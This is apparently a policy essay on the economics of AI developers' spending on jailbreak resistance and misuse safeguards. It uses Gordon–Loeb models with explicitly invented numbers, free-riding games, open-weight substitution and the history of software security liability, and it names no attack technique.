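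Some of them objected. Microsoft reportedly restricted its staff's use of the model while its lawyers reviewed the rule, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*. Three days after the launch, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers", but it gave no figure. Mowshowitz lists the retention rule among the reasons for slower revenue growth in the third quarter, along with unpopular models and a strong competitor. Nobody outside the company can separate these effects. For scale, losing 1% of that quarter's revenue would have cost $168 million, more than 1,700 times what the 2025 bounty programme paid out.

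In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) set out a replacement for its earlier policy, designed with more than 100 customers. Automated systems still look for misuse, but the records stay in storage that the customer controls. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, though customers pay their cloud provider for the storage. According to The Stack, OpenAI had introduced a similar arrangement the month before, so Anthropic may also have had to match a rival. On 23 November, Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026) reported that business customers could now keep the data on their own servers.

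Eligible customers could use Fable 5 with no storage until the replacement was ready. But in the same announcement, Anthropic argued that checking each exchange and then discarding it isn't enough to catch the most sophisticated misuse. It temporarily accepted a weaker safeguard to keep those customers, which suggests that the commercial cost was substantial.

Identity checks also put off customers. Security professionals and biologists who want Anthropic's strongest models with looser safeguards have to apply and pass vetting. In September, Mythos 5.1 was open only to a set of US organisations, and everyone else with a legitimate need had to use a weaker model or go to a competitor. Anthropic has not published how many applicants it turns away or how many customers never apply.

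### What developers do not publish

No leading developer publishes its total spending on safeguards. Outsiders can use proxies, but most measure only one part of the cost, and some can be misleading.

The number of authors on a paper is a weak guide to staffing. Author lists don't show how much time each person spent, and they leave out people whose work the company never publishes. The 2025 classifier paper lists more than 40 people and the 2026 paper lists 29, including two senior figures who gave only "high-level guidance". The drop is weak evidence that Anthropic was cutting back.

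Red-teaming hours show that a developer tested its safeguards, but an hour from a newcomer counts the same as an hour from an expert. The hours are also estimates from usage logs, and Sharma and colleagues warn that their estimate may be too high. Bounty payouts are even harder to interpret, since a small total could mean a strong defence, low rewards or little interest from skilled attackers.

Computing overhead can be measured precisely, but it leaves out the research that reduced the computing the classifiers need. Anthropic's overhead fell by more than 95% while its protection held steady or improved, so a rule requiring developers to use a fixed share of their computing for safeguards would have penalised that progress. The business a developer gives up by blocking harmless requests or insisting on data storage may be better evidence of its priorities, because it is costly to fake. But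 this measure can also mislead, since a poorly made classifier annoys customers too, without stopping many attackers.

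## Estimating the harm and the gap in incentives

To decide whether to spend more on safeguards, a developer needs to know, besides their cost, how much harm the next dollar would prevent and how much of that harm the developer would otherwise pay for. The standard way to work this out comes from computer security. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. In their model, the company bears the whole loss. Counting everyone's losses in the same calculation gives the best level of spending for society, while counting only the developer's gives the level the developer would choose.

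### The Gordon–Loeb model

The model uses six symbols:

- *λ* is the loss, in dollars, if a breach happens.
- *t* is the probability that someone attempts one.
- *L* = *tλ* combines the two.
- *v*, the vulnerability, is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the company spends nothing more on security. The expected loss without further spending is therefore *vL*.
- *z* is the extra amount the company spends.
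- *S*(*z*, *v*) is the probability that an attempt succeeds after the company has spent *z*.

Spending *z* lowers the expected loss from *vL* to *S*(*z*, *v*)*L*, so the company's net gain is

[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*

Gordon and Loeb assume that each additional dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, and that no amount of spending eliminates it. The company should therefore keep spending until another dollar reduces the expected loss by only one dollar.

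To say how much that is, they needed a formula for *S*, and they tried two:

*S* = *v* / (*αz* + 1)<sup>*β*</sup>  and  *S* = *v*<sup>*αz* + 1</sup>

Here *α* and *β* describe how much protection the money buys. With either formula, the best spending is always less than 1/*e* of the expected loss, or about 37%, and it is often far less. If *β* = 1 in the first formula, the best spending as a fraction of the expected loss is (√*x* − 1)/*x*, where *x* = *αvL*. This fraction is never more than 25%, which it reaches when *x* = 4. In this case, a company that expects to lose $400,000 should never spend more than $100,000.

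The best amount to spend is zero under both formulas when the vulnerability is low, and under the second formula also when it is very high. With *L* at $400,000 and *α* at 0.00001, the second formula implies that the company should spend only if *v* is between about 0.1 and 0.7. Gordon and Loeb's example of very high vulnerability is a company's plan to sell one of its businesses, when so many people know about the plan that watching them all would achieve little.

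They left open whether the 37% ceiling holds for every formula that meets their assumptions, and later work showed that it doesn't. Kjell Hausken found the first exceptions, but Willemson points out in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that Hausken changed the assumptions, for example by letting early spending achieve less than later spending. Willemson then found formulas that keep the original assumptions and can justify spending close to 50% of the expected loss. Without one technical requirement about smoothness, the figure can get arbitrarily close to 100%.

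Willemson's formula is *S* = *v*(1 − *z*/*b*)<sup>*k*</sup>, where *b* is the price of complete protection. When *k* is close to 1, protection is almost proportional to spending. Suppose complete protection costs $95, half that money buys half the protection, and the expected loss is $100. Each dollar spent then prevents slightly more than a dollar of loss, so the company should spend the full $95.

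The 37% ceiling holds as long as each further dollar removes no larger a fraction of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Spending on jailbreak resistance may not work this way. A developer that fixes its worst weaknesses first will get less and less for its money. But an attacker needs only one gap, so if ten gaps are equally easy to exploit, closing nine may achieve little until the developer closes the tenth.

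There is little evidence about which formula is realistic, even for ordinary computer security. *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, a later paper by Willemson, discusses a Japanese study of email viruses that favoured the second of Gordon and Loeb's formulas but compared it only with the first. Thirty-seven per cent is therefore not a safe upper limit for an AI developer's budget.

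### A developer with invented numbers

Suppose a developer faces 1,000 serious attempts a year to misuse its model. If it spends nothing more on resistance, 40% of them succeed, and each success does $1 million of harm on average. The expected harm is then $400 million a year. Suppose also that spending reduces the harm according to

*H*(*z*) = 400 / (1 + *z*/10)

where *z* is the developer's yearly spending and both amounts are in millions of dollars. Spending here means everything the developer gives up for resistance, including profit lost to false positives. The first $10 million halves the harm to $200 million. Halving it again takes another $20 million, and the next halving takes $40 million.

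All these numbers are invented. The curve is Gordon and Loeb's first formula with *β* = 1, and it has some support from machine learning. Tsoy uses a curve of the same form for the cost of AI accidents, because a model's errors tend to fall this way as training data grows. But Tsoy applies it to everyday errors, not to attackers who look for whatever weaknesses remain.

Call the developer's share of the loss *s*. The developer wants to keep its own total, *s* × *H*(*z*) + *z*, as low as possible. At any level of spending, another dollar prevents 40/(1 + *z*/10)² dollars of harm, and the developer saves only the fraction *s* of that. It stops when its saving falls to one dollar, which happens when

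(1 + *z*/10)² = 40*s*

For society, *s* is 1, because all the harm counts. The square root of 40 is 6.32, so *z* is 53.2 and the remaining harm is 63.2. About 6% of attempts would still succeed. Accepting that rate is best for society, because preventing another dollar of harm would cost more than a dollar.

| Share of the loss | 40*s* | Yearly spending ($ million) | Harm left ($ million) | Spending plus harm ($ million) |
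|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (society) | 40 | 53.2 | 63 | 116 |
| 25% | 10 | 21.6 | 126 | 148 |
| 5% | 2 | 4.1 | 283 | 287 |
| 2.5% or less | 1 or less | 0 | 400 | 400 |

A developer that bears 5% of the harm stops investing in jailbreak resistance when one more dollar would prevent $20 of harm, because only $1 of that harm would fall on the developer. A developer that bears less than 2.5% invests nothing, because even the first dollar, which prevents $40 of harm, would save it less than a dollar.

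When a developer pays for only a small share of the harm, raising that share a little can prevent a lot of harm. If the share rises from 5% to 25%, the developer spends $17.5 million more and the harm falls by $156 million. Raising it from 25% to 100% adds $31.6 million of spending but prevents only another $63 million of harm. Courts, customers and regulators could therefore prevent much of the avoidable harm without making the developer pay for all of it.

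The example also shows how the Gordon–Loeb percentages can mislead someone judging a developer's budget. A developer that bears 10% of the harm expects to lose $40 million and spends $10 million, which is 25% of that loss and the highest percentage that this curve can justify for a company. That spending still leaves $200 million of harm, more than three times what would remain at the level of spending that is best for society.

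### What counts towards the share

To estimate the share of harm a real developer bears, one would have to add up all the ways the harm costs it money. In the example, suppose $30 million of the $400 million in yearly harm falls on the developer's own customers, and the developer loses 40% of that amount, or $12 million, through cancelled contracts and lower prices. If it also expects to pay $8 million in settlements and fines for harm to everyone else, it bears $20 million of the total, or 5%.

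Only payments that fall when the harm falls give the developer a reason to spend on jailbreak resistance. A fixed insurance premium of $20 million a year would cost the developer just as much, but it would be the same whether the model was easy or hard to jailbreak, so it counts as a share of zero in the calculation above.

Incentives can also lead a developer to work on the wrong kind of harm. In this example, customers recover 40% of their losses from the developer, while outsiders recover about 2%. A developer that responds to that difference would work first on jailbreaks that embarrass its customers, such as the one that made DPD's chatbot insult the company, and would leave most of the harm unaddressed.

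### When other developers matter

So far the developer has had no competitors. But attackers can choose among several models, so the harm one developer prevents depends partly on the others. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, describes three ways in which the efforts of several parties can combine, using the example of a city's defences:

- **Total effort:** there is one wall, and its strength depends on the sum of everyone's work.
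- **Weakest link:** the wall is only as good as its lowest point.
- **Best shot:** there are several walls, and only the highest matters.

When security depends on the parties' total effort or on the single best effort, the party that gets the most benefit for its costs does all the work, and everyone else free rides. That party considers only its own benefit, so it does too little for the group as a whole. If the parties are all alike, adding more of them doesn't increase the total amount of work, even though more people would benefit from stronger security.

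When protection depends on the weakest link, the party with the least benefit relative to its costs sets the level of effort for everyone, because the others gain nothing by doing more. If all the parties are alike, this produces the right amount of effort, unless they all do too little because each expects the others to.

Published research into safeguards is closest to best shot. The harm from attacks that several models could support is closer to weakest link, since attackers can pick the easiest model to break. The weakest-link comparison is inexact because everyone in Varian's city suffers when the wall fails, whereas a developer suffers mainly when an attacker uses that developer's model.

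*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies a case where one party's carelessness directly harms another. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but it has no time to screen bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 came from Malta in a transferred bag.

In their numerical example, there are two airlines, and a bomb costs the airline whose plane it destroys 1,000. An airline without screening has a 20% chance of suffering this from its own bags. An unscreened airline also has a 10% chance of passing a bomb to the other. Screening costs 185. The expected cost to each airline is as follows:

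| | Other airline screens | Other airline doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|
| This airline screens | 185 | 285 |
| This airline doesn't screen | 200 | 280 |

Screening is cheaper for an airline if the other airline also screens (185 rather than 200), but not screening is cheaper if the other doesn't (280 rather than 285). Screening is less valuable in the second case because, even if it keeps bombs out of the airline's own bags, a bomb from elsewhere may still destroy the plane. Both airlines would be better off if both screened, but they can get stuck with neither screening. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that persuading enough companies to invest could lead the rest to follow.

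Something similar could happen among AI developers if the public or a government reacted to one company's failure by restricting all of them. A careful developer could then lose business because of a rival's jailbreak, just as a careful airline can lose a plane because of a bag from another airline, which would give the developer less reason to be careful. But attackers tend to leave the careful developer alone when a rival's model is easy to break.

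In *Secure or Insure?*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) model a "weakest-target" game, in which the attacker hits whoever has the least protection and everyone else escapes unharmed. In almost every case they examined, the players spent more on protection than was best for the group, because each tried to stay slightly ahead of the least protected.

Players in that game bear all of their own losses. A jailbroken developer bears only part of the harm, but even a small share can create some of the same pressure. Suppose attackers would do the full $400 million of harm a year through whichever of two equally capable models was easier to jailbreak. A developer that bears 5% of the harm done through its model would save $20 million a year by having the more resistant one, so it might spend almost that much to overtake its rival. That is nearly five times the $4.1 million it would spend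 if attackers did not switch models. If the rival's defences stayed the same, victims would be no better off, because attackers would do the same harm through the rival's model.

The weakest-target game best fits attacks that many models can support, because attackers can compare defences by trying them. Kunreuther and Heal mention a contrasting case, the LoJack, a hidden device for recovering stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so each owner who buys it also helps protect other people's cars. A developer can't hide its model's resistance this way from people who are free to test it. For attacks that only the most capable models can support, there may be only one or two targets, and better resistance is more likely to stop the attack altogether.

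### When the harm moves elsewhere

If attackers who fail with one model succeed with another, society gains less from the first developer's spending. Suppose half of the harm this developer prevents would simply move to another company's model or to an open-weight one. Each dollar then does half as much good, and the equation for society becomes

(1 + *z*/10)² = 20

The best *z* falls from 53.2 to 34.7. At that level, the harm done with this developer's model would be $89 million, and another $155 million of harm would move elsewhere. The total of $245 million is still well below $400 million.

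The developer's choice doesn't change, because it pays nothing for harm done with someone else's model. With a 5% share, it still spends $4.1 million, which is too little under either assumption. Even if nine-tenths of the harm moved to other models, the best spending for society would be $10 million, more than twice what the developer spends.

A developer that pays for a large share of the harm done with its model can also spend too much on jailbreak resistance. In this example, a developer that paid for all the harm would spend $53.2 million, while the best amount for society is only $34.7 million. Part of the developer's spending would drive attackers to its competitors. The right share here is 50%. The more attackers can switch to other models, the less sense it makes to have a developer pay for all the harm.

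### Whether open-weight models make the spending pointless

Attackers blocked by one developer's model seem able to cause nearly all of the same harm with an open-weight model. If an attacker who meets a refusal can download a model that never refuses, the careful developer pays for its classifiers and annoys its customers without making anyone safer. This argument becomes more persuasive as open-weight models improve. In October 2026, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that, according to researchers, China's embrace of open-weight models was closing the gap in AI capability with the United States.

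In the running example, the argument succeeds completely only if more than 97.5% of the prevented harm would move to other models. Below that, some spending is still worthwhile for society. The true figure depends on what the attacker needs. It may well be close to 97.5% for help that open-weight models can already give. In that case, the developer of a closed model can do little beyond stopping people who wouldn't bother to find and run another model.

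Safeguards can still prevent harm from the newest abilities, because open-weight models take some months to match the best closed ones. Suppose the developer releases a new model once a year and open-weight models match it after six months. If safeguards prevent harm in the first half of the year but only move it to those models in the second, half the harm moves overall, and the best amount to spend is again $34.7 million. It would be $21.6 million with a lag of three months and $8.3 million with a lag of one month, which is still twice what the developer with a 5% share spends.

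A developer that releases models more often has more to protect. If it launched a new model every six months, open-weight models that were six months behind would never match its latest one. Spending on safeguards can also keep its value after open-weight models catch up with a given model, because the developer can use the same methods on the next one.

The reply is weaker if attackers are willing to wait. Someone who fails in March may carry out the same attack with an open-weight model in September, in which case the safeguards have only delayed the harm. The delay still gives defenders time to adapt, but that time is worth much less when there is nothing to repair, as with a fraud that works by deceiving people.

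Both sides are therefore right about different kinds of harm. Open-weight models are a good reason to spend less on blocking help that is already freely available, but not to leave a new and dangerous ability unprotected, unless the lag before open-weight models catch up has almost disappeared or the extra time is of no use.

### How the estimate can go wrong

The calculation is only as accurate as its estimate of expected harm, which could easily be too high or too low by a factor of ten. The table shows how an error of that size would change the example.

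| Yearly harm with no spending ($ million) | Best spending for society ($ million) | Spending at a 5% share ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 0 |
| 400 | 53.2 | 4.1 |
| 4,000 | 190 | 34.7 |

The best spending varies less than the harm does because it depends on a square root, but it still varies nineteenfold. In every row, the developer with a 5% share spends far too little. An observer can therefore be fairly confident that this developer underspends, but would have very little idea by how much.

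If the three estimates are equally likely, planning for the middle one also leads to the wrong amount of spending. The average harm is then $1,480 million, and the best spending is about $112 million, more than twice the amount for the middle estimate. The highest estimate accounts for most of the average, so it deserves the most scrutiny, even from someone who thinks it is probably wrong.

Rare disasters cause a similar problem. Suppose ordinary misuse accounts for $100 million of the original $400 million in yearly harm, and the rest comes from a 1% chance each year of a disaster that costs $30 billion. There is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without such a disaster. Anyone who relied on that record would put the yearly harm at $100 million and conclude that society should spend $21.6 million rather than $53.2 million.

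More years of experience would improve the estimate only slowly. Ten years without a disaster would be about 90% likely if the annual chance of one were 1%, and about 99% likely if it were 0.1%. Ten such years would therefore hardly distinguish the two cases, although the expected harm from disasters is ten times larger at the higher rate. An estimate of this part of the harm has to come from judgments about what attackers could do with the model.

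Disasters also reduce the developer's share, because the damages may exceed what the company can pay. A developer that paid for all ordinary misuse and none of the disaster would seem to be covering all the harm seen so far, although its true share would be 25%.

Gordon and Loeb deliberately leave catastrophic losses out of their model. They assume that a company cares only about the average outcome, which they consider unrealistic when a single loss could be immense. A company that wanted to avoid such risks would spend more than the model's optimal amount, as would a society that preferred paying a known sum every year to facing a small chance of catastrophe.

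The curve may also overstate how much harm each dollar prevents. If each dollar were half as effective, the harm would be 400/(1 + *z*/20). Society should then spend more, $69.4 million, and would still suffer $89 million of harm. The developer with a 5% share would spend nothing, because even its first dollar would save it no more than a dollar. Evidence that safeguards work less well than expected can therefore widen the gap between what society should spend and what the developer chooses to spend.

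Start-up costs could have the same effect. Gordon and Loeb assume that a company already has some security in place, so even a little extra spending helps. But a developer may have to hire a team and build a classifier before resistance improves at all. In the original example, the developer with a 5% share is only $1.7 million better off spending $4.1 million than spending nothing, so a start-up cost above $1.7 million would deter it. The same spending would be worthwhile for society even with a start-up cost of $110 million.

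## What the history of software security shows

The developer in the running example spends too little on jailbreak resistance because it bears only 5% of the harm. Software vendors have worked under similar conditions for decades. They sell programs with flaws that attackers can exploit, and usually only the vendor can repair them. Most of the damage falls on customers and strangers. What vendors did, and what eventually changed their behavior, is the closest available evidence of how AI developers are likely to behave.

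### Why vendors sold insecure programs

In 2001 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* that bad incentives were at least as much to blame for insecure software as technical shortcomings. Many engineers had seen insecure software as a technical problem, to be solved with better tools.

Some of his evidence came from cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal in the United States, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer, and meeting it was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. US banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security. Other differences between the countries could explain part of this, but the comparison suggests that making a company pay for failures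 can improve how it spends its security budget, whether or not the budget grows.

Software vendors also had a strong reason to hurry. People choose an operating system partly because other people use it and write programs for it, and switching later is expensive, so an early leader can end up with most of the market. Anderson described the resulting policy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and considered it perfectly rational. Strict security could also make a new system less attractive, because it made programming harder for the outside developers whose software would attract users. Anderson explained the weak security of Windows 95 and 98 this way. AI developers face a similar choice when their safeguards annoy the programmers who build on their models.

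Buyers could not tell secure products from insecure ones, just as used-car buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones. Governments tried to help with official evaluations. Under an early US standard, the Orange Book, the government tested products that it planned to use itself. Under a later European scheme, the vendor chose and paid the evaluator, which gave it a reason to pick a lenient one. The international standard that followed, the Common Criteria, kept this arrangement. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed evaluations under it and found none satisfactory, though disputed cases are not a representative sample. Any AI developer that pays for outside tests of its own safeguards has the same incentive to choose a lenient evaluator.

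### Licences and financial losses

Vendors have protected themselves from lawsuits mainly through their licences. A typical licence offers the program "as is", with no promise that it is secure, and limits what the vendor will pay if something goes wrong, often to the price of the program. A large company may be able to negotiate better terms, but an ordinary user has to accept the standard ones or do without the program.

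A stranger who never accepted the licence could still sue for negligence, but US courts generally apply the economic-loss rule, which usually bars recovery of financial losses that involve no injury or property damage. For example, if a flaw in a program lets a thief copy a company's customer list, the company may lose millions, but nobody is injured and nothing is broken. Older law on physical products is more generous to victims. Dempsey (2023), in *Cybersecurity's Third Rail*, recalls a case in which New York's highest court held the carmaker Buick liable after a faulty wheel supplied by another firm collapsed and injured the driver.

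Software licences stop most customers from suing the vendor, and the economic-loss rule stops many outsiders. Cyber insurance can spread a victim's losses, but it doesn't by itself make the vendor pay for them.

### Worms, customers and Microsoft

Microsoft made security a higher priority without having lost a major lawsuit over flaws in its software. In 2001 two worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread by themselves through computers running its web server software. That September the research firm Gartner advised businesses hit by both worms to look for alternatives to that software. In January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features, a policy the company called Trustworthy Computing. Microsoft then stopped work on new Windows features for weeks while thousands of engineers took security training and searched the existing code for flaws.

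Microsoft's case is a good example of customer pressure working, but the circumstances were favourable. The worms harmed the businesses that bought Microsoft's software, and those businesses could see which product had failed. Microsoft had also already won its main market, so a delay hurt it less than it would have hurt a newcomer. An AI developer in a close race with rivals has more to lose from a delay.

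The change also improved security. Microsoft reported well under half as many serious security bulletins for Windows Server 2003 as for Windows 2000 over the same length of time after release. This is the company's own count, and it covers only flaws that somebody found. Microsoft's search also missed important flaws, including one in Windows Server 2003 that the Blaster worm exploited in other versions of Windows in August 2003. A year later, Microsoft released an update to Windows XP that turned on a firewall by default. This offered broader protection than fixing more individual flaws, because a firewall can stop a worm from reaching a flaw that nobody has found yet.

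### Share prices

If investors punished vendors for insecure products, vendors would have a reason to protect even strangers. Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal tested whether investors do so in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (2007). They collected 147 announcements of flaws in the products of 18 vendors between 1999 and 2004, and compared each vendor's share price with the price expected from the wider market's movement. On average, the vendor lost about 0.6% of its value, or $860 million. The loss was greater when the flaw was severe or the vendor had no patch ready.

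The dollar figure is large because the sample included some enormous companies. As a percentage, the loss is smaller than many technology shares gain or lose on an ordinary day. It may also be temporary. TechCentral.ie's *Security disclosures tip the stock market* (2008) reports that Anthony Bettini of the security firm McAfee found Microsoft's shares were routinely lower on the days it released its regular patches, but the dips were minor and short-lived.

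Investors in both cases were reacting to news of a flaw, and in Bettini's case the news came with a patch. A vendor can try to avoid such losses by writing safer programs, but also by having a patch ready before the announcement or keeping quiet about a flaw it has found itself. The share-price evidence therefore supports a modest incentive to handle announcements well, but it is much weaker evidence of an incentive to prevent flaws.

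### Publishing flaws

Researchers who find a flaw can tell only the vendor or tell everyone. Publishing it puts pressure on the vendor but also informs attackers. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues studied both effects in *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (2004). In a 2010 paper on how vendors respond, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang found that disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. They also found that vendors responded faster to severe flaws and that open-source vendors patched sooner than others.

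The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyzes the group's data. Among flaws recorded between 2001 and 2003, vendors took longer to patch the public ones than those they had heard about privately, possibly because researchers tend to report the most dangerous flaws in private and vendors fix those first. But after adjusting for severity and other factors, the blog concludes that private disclosure made patches take about 35% longer, or 63% in a revised version.

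That conclusion seems to have the direction wrong. The model estimates the rate at which patches appear, so its positive result for private disclosure implies faster patching. Its results are also positive for open-source software and negative for small vendors, which makes sense only if positive means faster. The model also fits the data poorly, and the effect of private disclosure changes from year to year. Disclosure probably does speed up patches, as the 2010 paper found, but this re-analysis does not independently confirm it.

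Faster patches also protect only the customers who install them. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports on a study covering 15 months. Attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders patched them for about nine of those months, and defenders were ahead for six. Publishing flaws can therefore make vendors more responsive without immediately making their customers safer. Researchers who find jailbreaks have less settled habits about when to publish than software security researchers do.

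### Paying outsiders to find flaws

Vendors also began to pay for reports of security flaws. Netscape offered a bug bounty in 1995, Google started one for its Chrome browser in 2010, and Microsoft followed in 2013 after years of declining to pay. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner found in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (2013) that over about three years, Google paid roughly $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, and Mozilla paid roughly $570,000 for 190 in Firefox. Bounty hunters found 28% of the flaws that Google patched and announced in that period, and 24% of Mozilla's. Each program cost about $190,000 a year, roughly as much as employing one security engineer.

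These schemes raised security in the sense that they removed real flaws cheaply. How much harder they made the next attack depends on how many flaws were left. Anderson illustrates the problem with a program that has a million flaws, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender with 10 million hours will find about 10,000, but the chance that these include the attacker's flaw is only 1%. (Anderson gives 100,000 and 10%, which is ten times too many for the numbers he starts from and makes his own argument look weaker than it is.)

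Bounties help because different testers find different flaws, so a crowd can notice what a vendor's staff would miss. But removing flaws one at a time is slow when there are so many. Anderson points out that if half of the dangerous flaws are of the same type, a new compiler (the tool that turns a programmer's code into a working program) might remove all of those at once. A vendor gets the most from a bounty when a single report leads to a change like this. The number of rewards paid doesn't show how often that happens.

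### The failed attempts to make vendors liable

Some security experts wanted the law to make vendors pay directly for the harm. In *New National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023), the security writer Bruce Schneier says he has advocated this since at least 2003. According to Dempsey, proposals failed for decades because manufacturers objected strongly, others worried about slowing innovation, and the idea was difficult to turn into law. In *Design questions in the software liability debate*, Messieh (2024) traces the design questions that recur throughout that history. For example, a negligence law has to define what a careful vendor would have done, even though careful vendors also release programs with flaws.

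The Biden administration took up the idea in its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the administration proposed legislation to restrict vendors' ability to limit their liability, with a safe harbour for those that met certain standards. The strategy was aimed at vendors that failed to take reasonable precautions. In a passage quoted by NCJA, a US criminal justice association, the administration accepted that even the best security programmes could not prevent every flaw.

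Congress did not pass the legislation. In February 2025, after Donald Trump had returned to office, Dempsey acknowledged in *The MAGA Case for Software Liability* that one would normally presume the proposal dead, but argued that better software security would serve the new administration's own goals. Some senators have since proposed limiting the liability of major technology firms and the states' power to act against them. EPIC, a US privacy group, criticises that proposal in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*.

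In July 2026, the White House announced a scheme to share information about software flaws found by AI and get them patched faster (Hale, 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*). The scheme may well reduce harm, but it doesn't make vendors pay for the harm that remains.

The United States never tried general liability for insecure software, so its experience cannot show whether liability would have raised security. It is better evidence about the politics of liability. The three objections that Dempsey lists could all help AI developers resist similar proposals. A gap in incentives does not necessarily lead to a law that closes it, even after 20 years of complaints.

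### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has gone further with its Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for most hardware and software sold there, including operating systems, browsers and password managers. The act also covers cloud services that support a product's function, such as online storage for a connected camera's recordings.

Only part of the Act applies so far. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. For a flaw, the manufacturer must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform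 for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reported that the website for these reports was running by mid-September.

The reports go to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to national response teams. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that, in exceptional circumstances, the authorities can delay passing them on. Manufacturers are also expected to inform affected users. But this still differs from publishing a flaw to the world, so research on public disclosure may be little help in predicting how vendors will respond.

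The main requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act take effect on 11 December 2027. From then, according to Stanislavova's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), products must reach the market without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings. Manufacturers must provide free security updates, in most cases for at least five years. They can assess most products themselves, but higher-risk ones such as firewalls need an independent check. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could pay up to €1.25 billion.

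Companies are still waiting for much of the detail. The first standard came out on 18 November 2026 and sets out general principles, and more than 30 are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

It is too early to say whether the Act has made products safer. The duty to report can create a lot of work without preventing any flaws. The requirements for 2027 are more promising, because secure defaults and five years of updates protect customers who would never have asked for them. But the fines depend on whether a company has met its duties, not on how much harm victims suffer, and victims' compensation falls under the separate Product Liability Directive. The Act therefore gives companies a reason to comply but little additional reason to go further. The ban on known flaws could even discourage manufacturers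 from looking for them, unless regulators also punish poor testing.

### The case that vendors spent enough

All this assumes that vendors had been spending too little on security, which the number of flaws in their products doesn't prove. Perfect security would cost far more than it saved, and people benefit from getting useful software early. A vendor can also repair millions of copies with one patch, whereas a carmaker has to recall every car. Arora, Caulkins and Telang modeled this choice mathematically in *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006) and found that a vendor with a large market has good reason to release a program early and patch it afterwards. But in their model, a monopolist releases its program later and with fewer flaws than would be best for society.

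Suppose a program has 100 hidden flaws, and finding and removing each one before release would cost $50,000, or $5 million in total. Attackers will discover only five, which the vendor can then patch for $100,000 each. Waiting costs $500,000 plus whatever harm the attackers do before the patches arrive. For society, waiting is cheaper as long as each of the five flaws causes less than $900,000 of harm.

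A vendor that bears 5% of the harm will prefer to wait until each flaw causes $18 million in harm. For some flaws below that threshold, patching later costs the vendor less but costs everyone together more. Someone who sees only that the vendor releases early and patches often can't tell whether patching later is cheaper for everyone or only for the vendor.

Microsoft seems to have been doing too little about software security. It cut the number of serious security bulletins by more than half within a few years while remaining hugely profitable, so it had probably left some cheap improvements undone. But its earlier budget may have been reasonable given what it knew at the time. The worms of 2001 showed that flaws were more harmful than many people had thought, and a company that learns this should spend more on security.

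The argument for patching later is even weaker when the harm is irreversible or falls on third parties. A bank can refund stolen money, but a patch can't help someone already injured by a weapon that a jailbroken model helped build.

### How far the comparison applies to jailbreaks

A software patch usually closes a flaw for good, so the attacker has to find another, whereas a blocked jailbreak may work again after some rewording, as AISI expected with GPT-5.6. A classifier trained on many kinds of attack is closer to Anderson's new compiler, since it can stop attacks nobody has tried before. But it is less reliable than a compiler that rules out a type of flaw, and it also blocks some harmless requests.

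The developer of a closed model can update it for every user at once, without waiting for customers to install anything. The developer can also watch for attacks and ban the accounts responsible. A quick response is therefore more valuable than it was for software sold on a disc, but only if the developer keeps paying people to watch and respond.

Who is harmed probably matters most for incentives. Microsoft responded when its own customers were suffering and had begun to consider alternatives. Varian's example of hijacked home computers that attack someone else's website is a closer parallel for harm to outsiders. Anderson reports that Varian proposed making the network operators that carried such traffic bear the cost, because they could press their users to install protection or supply it themselves.

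| | Software | Jailbreaks | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can prevent the harm | Mainly the vendor | Mainly the developer, unless the model is open-weight | Yes |
| What an attacker needs | One usable flaw | One technique that works | Yes |
| What buyers can see | Little about security | Little, though outside testers can compare models | Mostly |
| Reward for being first | Large, because switching is expensive | Large, but many customers can switch models more easily | Partly |
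| Effect of a repair | Usually closes the flaw for good | May fail against a reworded attack | No, repairs are worth less |
| Speed of a repair | Depends on customers installing it | Immediate for all users of a closed model | No, repairs reach users faster |
| View of attacks | The vendor often sees little | The developer can monitor use and ban accounts | No, the developer can do more |
| Number of companies | Many thousands | A few at the frontier | No, regulators have fewer to watch |
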